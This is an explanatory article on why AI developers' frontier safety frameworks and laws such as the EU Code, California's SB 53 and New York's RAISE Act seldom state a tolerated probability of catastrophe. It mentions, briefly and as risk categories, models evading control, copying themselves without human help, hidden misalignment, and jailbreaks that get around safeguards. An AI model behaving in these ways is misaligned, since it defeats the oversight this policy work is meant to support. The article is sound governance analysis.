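# Why organisations resist quantified risk thresholds in AI safety policies

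## What is a quantified risk threshold?

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be before an activity must stop or change. A quantified risk threshold expresses both the probability and the severity as numbers, such as no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Aircraft and nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades. Since 2023, the leading AI developers have published policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable ("frontier") models, and on when a model would be too dangerous to train or release without stronger safeguards. Almost none of these frameworks states what probability of catastrophe the company would accept. Critics think outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company stayed within its own limits. Defenders reply that nobody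 can yet estimate such probabilities well enough for a number to be meaningful.

### Risk, and the kinds of threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the general management standard ISO 31000 defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including gains, whereas the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 limits it to the probability and severity of harm to people. The narrower definition suits a discussion of limits better, because a large benefit may be a reason to accept a risk but does not make the risk smaller.

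Each part can be a number (1 in 10,000; 1,000 deaths), a range (1 to 5%; 10,000 to 100,000 deaths) or a word ("likely"; "severe"), so a risk threshold need not contain any figures. Koessler and colleagues give the example "Only proceed if risk is deemed low", but add that regulators very rarely use such thresholds.

A threshold is a value, set in advance, above which an organisation must take further safety measures. Discussions of AI focus on three main kinds of threshold, which differ in what they measure.

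A *compute threshold* is set on the number of computing operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order set one at 10^26. Developers can easily count operations and forecast them before training starts, but the count is only a rough guide to danger, since a small, efficiently trained model may be hazardous and a huge one harmless. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to identify models that need closer study.

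A *capability threshold* is an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of being able to provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testers can check for this ability, but a capability is a stand-in for risk, because the chance of harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society can defend itself.

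A *risk threshold* concerns the harm itself. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. The threshold is quantified once X and Y are replaced with numbers.

Thresholds can be set on compute, capability or risk, each more relevant than the one before but harder to measure. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal test in theory but an immature one in practice, and they describe two uses for them. A company can compare a risk estimate directly with the risk threshold before it trains or releases a model. It can also use the risk threshold to set a capability threshold, by mapping the paths from a capability to a harm and finding the level of capability at which the risk would become too high. For now, they mainly recommend the second use.

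Two rarer kinds of threshold appear in the same literature. *Red lines* are capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. *Outcome-based thresholds* list intolerable outcomes and scenarios leading to them, and the developer tests whether its model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. In 2023, OpenAI used the name "risk thresholds" for what are capability thresholds under the definitions above. Because usage varies, a reader has to check whether a policy's threshold includes a probability rather than rely on its name.

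### How the frameworks arose

The first framework was the Responsible Scaling Policy of the AI developer Anthropic (2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic had taken advice from ARC Evals, now called METR, a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities. A week later METR published its own account of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue. METR wanted five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The limits were to be "specific observations about dangerous capabilities", with no mention of probabilities. METR also hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and those who thought it too early to worry. A rule based on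 test results lets the two camps agree on a policy while still disagreeing about how likely a catastrophe is, which may partly explain why the format caught on without including a probability.

Before hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Its own guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), recommended thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" whether a model had met one. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

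At the next summit, in Seoul, the practice of a few companies became a general promise. On 21 May 2024 the UK Government announced, in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Under the full text, archived in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies voluntarily agreed to publish safety frameworks before the following summit in France. Each framework was to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how the company had chosen them. If no safeguard could bring the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

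The definitions at the end of the text allow signatories to base their thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, the context of deployment or "other relevant risk factors", but it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A company could therefore honour the commitments without ever stating a probability, as long as someone could tell when its model had breached a threshold. The text does not specify who must be able to tell, and companies promised only to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk, "if at all".

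By February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described capability thresholds as the most common type of threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with a safety framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12.

### Three places for a number

A framework can contain many numbers and still lack a quantified risk threshold, because the numbers may give the size of a harm or a score on a test rather than the probability of harm that the company tolerates.

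Anthropic's first policy put numbers on both the size of the harm and the test score. It defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, on that order of scale, caused directly by an AI model. The test was a set of tasks that would each take a human specialist roughly two to eight hours, and it measured whether a model could operate and copy itself without human help. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic set the threshold low to leave a safety margin, and promised to repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold.

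These are real numbers, and another laboratory could rerun the tests. But the policy gives no estimate of how likely thousands of deaths would be if a model passed 49% of the tasks and the company carried on. For misuse, Anthropic planned to identify capabilities that would raise the risk "past an unacceptable threshold", but put no figure on the threshold. It attributed this to fundamental disagreements over which threats to plan for, what the current risk was and "what increase in risk is meaningful".

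The pattern has continued since that document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades one framework that counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework also specifies in advance which test results would indicate that a model may have reached a capability threshold. But it scored 10% on the criterion of stating risk tolerance (the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to accept) at least partly through probabilities.

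The dispute over quantified risk thresholds is about the probability of harm that a company will tolerate. Complaints that a policy is vague may refer to a different number. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit organisation, includes the criticism that updated frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". Read literally, that criticism could be met with a pass mark on a test, which would not specify a tolerated probability.

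### A worked example

Suppose a company adopts this rule: after safeguards, its models may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of deaths at the limit:

1/10,000 per year × 1,000 deaths = 0.1 deaths per year

A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people works out to an average of 0.1 deaths a year, or one a decade, although in practice either nobody dies or 1,000 people do. A 1 in 10 chance each year of a single death has the same average, as does a 1 in 10 million chance of a million deaths. Most people would not regard these three risks as equivalent, so regulators who set limits on deaths usually give several pairs of probability and severity instead of one expected value.

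The word "add" means that the limit covers marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what would exist without it. Koessler and colleagues advise stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. The company must also state its baseline. Anthropic's first policy left other companies' language models out of the baseline, because including them would let each firm point to the others' recklessness and call its own contribution small. Even with that exclusion, ten companies that each reached the limit would together add about a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, or one expected death per year.

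The figure is invented but not outlandish. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), tentatively proposes yearly risk limits in company policies, with 1 in 10,000 as an example for the fourth of Anthropic's safety levels. These limits apply to risk before safeguards, so exceeding one would call for stronger protection but would not by itself rule out release.

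Suppose a second company has a qualitative trigger, which is a condition for action stated in words, with no number for deciding whether a model meets it. The company will add safeguards once a model could "significantly help" a novice to build a biological weapon. Both companies run the same trial, in which novices complete a planning task 20% of the time without the model and 30% of the time with it.

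Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is significant help, because it is a 50% increase in successes but only one extra success in ten attempts. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports the same objection to the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's 2023 framework.

The first company must also estimate how often people will attempt such an attack. Suppose its analysts expect one serious attempt every 20 years, a rate of 0.05 a year, and conclude from the trial that the model would raise an attempt's chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. The added risk is 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025 a year, or 2.5 in 10,000, which is over the limit. A colleague who expects one attempt a century gets 0.5 in 10,000, which is comfortably under it. They still disagree about the risk, but both can now see that the disagreement is about how often people will try.

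If both companies publish their evidence and reasoning, an outsider could check the following:

| Question | Limit of 1 in 10,000 a year | "Significantly help" |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company do the assessment? | Yes | Yes |
| Did its own result cross the line? | Yes, by comparing two numbers | Only by adopting some reading of "significantly" |
| Does the result survive a second look? | Partly: others can change an input and recalculate | Partly: others can rerun the trial, but must still judge the answer |
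| Has the line moved since the last version? | Yes | Not if the words stay the same and the reading loosens |
| Is the line stricter than a competitor's? | Yes, if both use the same harm, period and baseline | Hardly ever |
| Was the real risk below the line? | No | No |

The last row shows a limit to what a quantified threshold can achieve. If the true risk of the event is exactly 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of a decade without it is 99.9%. If the risk is a hundred times higher, the chance is still about 90%. Ten years without the event would barely help anyone distinguish a company that stayed within its threshold from one that exceeded it a hundredfold. A quantified threshold improves evaluability, the degree to which an outsider can tell whether a company kept its commitment, but only for the company's stated estimate rather than the actual risk.

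The second company could close much of the gap without naming a probability if it declared in advance that a rise of ten percentage points in the trial counts as significant help. Observers with the same data would then agree on whether the model had met the trigger, as the British guidance asked, though they would still not know how much risk a nine-point rise would carry. Many specialists seem to care more about whether a threshold can be checked than whether it is numerical. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts which qualities thresholds should have. They generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that governments should be able to enforce them. "Quantitative" was also an option, but it is not on the paper's list of qualities on which participants agreed.

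## What numbers do AI companies' policies contain?

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI contain many figures, but none of the five companies states what probability of catastrophe it would accept. Most describe how large a harm must be before the framework covers it, or how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. The table below sorts the main figures. It uses the documents in force in late 2026 for Anthropic and OpenAI, and for the other three the versions that SaferAI, an organisation working on AI risk management, graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

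| Company | Size of the harm | Capability or test result | Tolerated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For novel biological and chemical weapons, at least as bad as COVID-19; otherwise in words | AI progress at double the usual rate, or models that could replace all research staff at a cost within a factor of 5 | None |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars; in a newer document, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion | A generation of model progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 | None |
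| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", with no definition | Levels in words, paired with numbered security levels | None |
| Meta | Named outcomes, in words | Threat scenarios, in words | None |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | Thresholds in a draft, absent from the final version | None |

### How large a harm counts

OpenAI has two frameworks in force. The *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets out OpenAI's own approach, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets new legal duties. When OpenAI released the newer framework, it wrote that the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

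The two documents define the harm differently. The Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so its threshold is at least 20 times lower for deaths and 100 times lower for money. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework reflects its own evolving practice and may therefore define catastrophic risk in its own way. The lower figures only widen the range of harms that OpenAI has to assess, and do not mean that it became more cautious in the year between the two documents.

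xAI's figures are more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. It gives no equivalent for loss of control over an AI system. A company willing to run a 1 in 10 chance of such an event and a company that would stop at 1 in a million could publish the same figures.

Anthropic's first policy used figures of this kind, but the company has since moved away from them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves the figures in statutes to separate compliance documents. The comparison with COVID-19 remains in a footnote on novel weapons.

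Google DeepMind ties its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". For misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, the company calls its levels exploratory and says it attaches no "risk acceptance criteria" to them.

Meta uses outcome-based thresholds. Its list of catastrophic outcomes includes widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. One of its threat scenarios is an automated attack that breaks into a fully patched corporate network and steals critical intellectual property, for much less than such a service costs on the black market. Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail and the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. The word "uniquely" makes this a test of marginal risk. If attackers can already do the same thing with other tools, the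 model does not meet the condition, however much harm may follow.

### Capability levels and test scores

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. They correspond to the top two of the three tiers in the newer framework, which describes them as follows for two kinds of risk.

| | High (Tier 2) | Critical (Tier 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carries out the full production cycle of a biological threat without human help |
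| Cyber | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a high-level goal |

OpenAI calls the cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", and before release it runs tests with pass marks fixed in advance. But the tier descriptions contain no scores, and the decision on whether a model has reached a tier is "a holistic judgment" on all the evidence. This allows OpenAI to err on the side of caution. In August 2026, for example, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model Astra. However, an outsider cannot tell from the policy's text alone when OpenAI should err on the side of caution.

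SaferAI singles out only one figure in OpenAI's capability thresholds, in the threshold for self-improvement. A model meets that threshold if it brings about a generation's worth of progress, like the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one-fifth the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

Google DeepMind pairs its capability levels with security levels devised by the think tank RAND. The security levels are numbered according to how capable an attacker the defences should withstand, but they don't give the chance that someone steals the model.

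xAI at one point had thresholds that anyone could compare with a test result. According to SaferAI, its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version, of August 2025, did not. In July 2025 the company had released its model Grok 4, whose performance on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The order of events does not prove that the model's results prompted the change. It does illustrate why a company might regret publishing a score, since any reader can hold the next model against it.

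Even an exact test score is different from a tolerated probability. As an example of a measurable limit on safeguards, SaferAI suggests that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, should succeed less than 1% of the time. That 1% is a probability, but it is the probability that a single attempt gets through. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

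1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

and for 500 attempts it is over 99%. To get from there to the chance of a catastrophe, a company would have to estimate how many people will try, how often the model's answer would turn a failing plot into a working one, and how many people would die. Two companies could both meet the 1% limit and impose very different risks because one has a thousand times as many users. A score on a test of dangerous knowledge is a further step away, because it leaves out the attackers altogether.

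### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic has revised its framework more openly than most companies, and its changelog, which often gives reasons, shows why it removed numbers. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that the first version committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Several numerical rules supported that commitment. Anthropic was to test its models at least every three months, use 1% of compute for elicitation (drawing out everything a model can do), and keep a sixfold buffer, measured in effective computing power, between the models it tested and a dangerous threshold.

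Version 2.0, of October 2024, removed the last two rules and relaxed the first. It replaced the 1% rule with a requirement that testers match the effort a realistic adversary would make, and the buffer with a requirement for "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would change a model's abilities. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It lengthened the interval between tests to six months because the shorter one had led teams to run tests often instead of improving them. It kept the trigger of a fourfold increase in effective computing power.

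In the same version, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance. Instead, it would make the case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. It argued that predefined tests may miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each set in advance. It also downgraded the threshold for models that could operate and copy themselves without human help, the one with a pass mark of half the tasks. Reaching it would now lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would not automatically require stricter safeguards.

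On the day it published version 2.0, Anthropic also reviewed its compliance with the previous version. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late and replaced some of the autonomy tasks named in the policy. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer because its techniques could not make such predictions confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic judged the resulting risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance.

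This review could identify a three-day delay only because the old rules set a precise interval for testing, rather than promising to test "regularly". Anthropic's reasons for dropping the precise rules vary in strength. If no technique can establish how far a model is from a threshold, a company cannot honestly promise a sixfold margin. Anthropic added that quantitative predictions may become necessary later. It had a weaker reason for changing the interval between tests, which it could measure but found burdensome to keep to.

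Later versions of Anthropic's policy continued in the same direction. In March 2025, the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. By February 2026, it was struggling to show that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and wrote that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0, released two weeks later, separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, because the company feared that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace.

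In version 3.4 of its policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, the company writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It says developers should instead make a strong argument for safety, but admits that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

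Version 3.4 contains many figures, but most of them concern procedure rather than how dangerous a model may be. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its current models, every three to six months. It must also share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees and ask outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. The company controls all of these quantities, and outsiders can check whether it meets some of the deadlines.

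### A numerical threshold in use

The main exception is the threshold for automated research. Models meet it if they could fully replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of 5, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold combined gain, so a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

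Anthropic redefined this threshold twice in under five months. Version 3.0 could be read as requiring a doubling of either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified capabilities. Version 3.4 added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level. Anthropic noted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The number remained two throughout, but the quantity that had to double changed. Redefining the quantity moves a numerical limit in a way that a reader looking only at the figure would miss, though here the changelog recorded it.

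Applying the threshold takes further judgement. Anthropic has to compare the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible to Anthropic that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

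In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). With the ninefold baseline from Anthropic's example, that would be a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. The difference is surely smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the mid-July models had not crossed the threshold, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that they had.

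METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The threshold is only an early warning.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy allows this because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. One day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. Including expectations makes sense for a warning, because measurements of past progress arrive late, but it also makes it harder to check whether the threshold has been met. Zinner points out that Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models, so the public does not have enough evidence to check the company's conclusion.

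### How companies describe acceptable risk

OpenAI comes closest to a numerical risk threshold. In its Frontier Governance Framework, the company says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It will not release a model if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds "acceptable levels", and it records why it considers a risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning might fail. But the section on accepting risk gives no figure for the acceptable level, so someone who obtained OpenAI's estimate still could not tell whether it was too high.

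Other limits are expressed in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.4 calls for a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but does not quantify "significantly". Meta aims to reduce risk to "moderate levels". OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an AI safety forum, objects that the sections on safeguards generally omit the "level of assurance" and so are not much of a commitment.

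Some companies do rate likelihood. Cohere, a Canadian developer, grades the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, and the chipmaker NVIDIA scores risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. Neither company turns its ratings into a maximum tolerated probability, and SaferAI found no sign that NVIDIA applies its scores to specific catastrophe scenarios. Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the section headings in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, give the conclusions in words. They describe severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment as "low".

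### The SaferAI grades

METR, the Frontier Model Forum and the UK's AI Safety Institute have each described what the frameworks have in common without scoring them. In a December 2025 study, SaferAI set out to measure how far the frameworks fall short of risk management in other hazardous industries. It scored the 12 companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit, but not the six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, because they had published none.

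The researchers used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all the results for consistency. The team read only the frameworks, took them at face value, and gave less credit for saying a company "may" do something than for saying it "will".

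| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. The Emirati company G42 came third, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

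Meta scored highest on defining its risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. No company combined a probability with a severity. OpenAI and Magic received 10% on that criterion because they put a size on severe harm, and Meta received 10% because it hoped to encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. No company described a process for deciding how much risk to tolerate, such as consulting the public.

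SaferAI gives two reasons why companies should state their risk tolerance explicitly. Without an explicit tolerance, a company sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders have nothing to examine. An explicit tolerance also gives people a reference point, so they notice if the company later lowers its standards.

The rubric's criteria come from a framework that Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, had proposed with colleagues, and which borrows from aviation, nuclear power and banking. Those industries can draw on decades of experience with accidents to set limits, and AI developers could object that they have no comparable record. SaferAI partly accepts this and calls its benchmark aspirational. Its results also lend the objection some support, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39%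 on risk analysis and evaluation. This suggests that nobody in the industry yet knows how to do risk analysis and evaluation well. The objection does not excuse the median governance score of 20%, since a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without forecasting anything.

The rubric also gives credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality, as SaferAI acknowledges. A company that announced it would tolerate a 1 in 10 chance of killing a million people would satisfy the criterion on probability and severity. This is a serious flaw if readers treat the scores as a ranking of the companies' safety. It matters less for judging whether outsiders can hold a company to account, because they could at least criticise a limit that lax. Taken literally, the criterion is also slightly wrong, since it requires the product of probability and severity instead of a number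 for each.

Companies that are careful in practice but legally cautious about written commitments can also object that the study grades documents, not conduct. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind because it made more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's index also ranks Google DeepMind higher. Grading documents can also give companies credit for commitments they don't keep. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

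A separate SaferAI criterion gives credit for a risk tolerance stated in words rather than as a probability, and a description of an unacceptable scenario is enough. Meta scored 75% on this criterion with such a description, while Google DeepMind scored 10%. This weakens the objection that SaferAI simply demands numbers nobody can supply.

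## What do governments ask for?

Governments have not set a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe either. The European Union, California and New York all use an exact amount of computing power to decide which models their rules cover, and the two American states also use figures to define how large a catastrophe must be. For probability, however, the texts use words such as "acceptable", "material" and, in a version of New York's law that legislators later replaced, "unreasonable". These words serve different purposes, and among current rules only the European text uses one to limit what a company may release.

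### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to comply, and its Safety and Security chapter contains the rules on acceptable risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Even so, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

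A signatory to the Code must first estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. It can choose the form of these estimates, which "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The Code's examples include a score of "moderate", a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

The company then sets acceptance criteria by defining tiers of model capability for each risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. The company may add risk estimates to the tiers but does not have to. It must justify how its use of the tiers ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, for example in case testers missed some of the model's capabilities or users get around the safeguards. The company may go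 ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model. It must also add safeguards and assess the risks again.

So there is a limit, but each company decides where it lies. The Code does not define "acceptable", and the margin need only be "appropriate for the systemic risk". Anthropic had already dropped its sixfold buffer because it had no reliable way to establish one, so the drafters may have had good reason not to set a figure for the margin. The required justification is more demanding, because it is hard to explain why a capability tier keeps risk acceptable without some view of how likely harm is at that tier, although a company can express that view in words rather than numbers.

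The EU's AI Office, which oversees these rules, sees more than the public does. Signatories give it their unredacted framework and, before releasing a model, a report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. They must also forecast when they will have a model that passes the highest tier any of their models has reached so far, and the Code suggests expressing the forecast as a time range or probability distribution. A company may therefore give the AI Office a probability that a dangerous capability will arrive by a certain date, but describe the harm it might cause only in qualitative terms.

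### California and New York

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. The text, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition excludes risks from information that people could already get from a source other than a foundation model. Anthropic's first policy used a similar baseline.

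Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The company chooses these thresholds itself. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

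The word "material" therefore determines which risks a company has to address, but does not limit how large those risks can be. Suppose a developer estimated a 1 in 10 chance that its new model would cause a catastrophe, published an honest summary of that assessment and released the model anyway. The release would not in itself violate SB 53, provided the company's own framework allowed it.

New York came closer to setting a limit on risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally stated that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests, and the attorney general could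 seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. "Unreasonable", like "acceptable", doesn't specify a number, but under this version a court could have overruled the developer's interpretation of it.

Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature dropped the ban in negotiations. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies had urged major changes and suggested that the bill follow California's more closely, and that the ban was among the provisions dropped. When Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, she complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Legislators could have answered a complaint like that by defining "unreasonable",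 but the amendments removed the ban instead.

Hochul signed those amendments on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, and companies can now be penalised for failing to comply with their own frameworks. New York also added an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. That office might one day ask for more precise thresholds, but the statute doesn't specify a probability on which to base them.

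| Text | Status in December 2026 | Computing power | Size of harm | Word for the probability | What the word does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | In use; voluntary | 10^25 operations (set in the AI Act) | No figure | "Acceptable" | Limits what a company may release |
| SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | Determines which risks to address |
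| RAISE Act, original | Replaced | More than 10^26, at a cost above $100 million | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Unreasonable" | Banned release |
| RAISE Act, final | Takes effect in January 2027 | More than 10^26 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |

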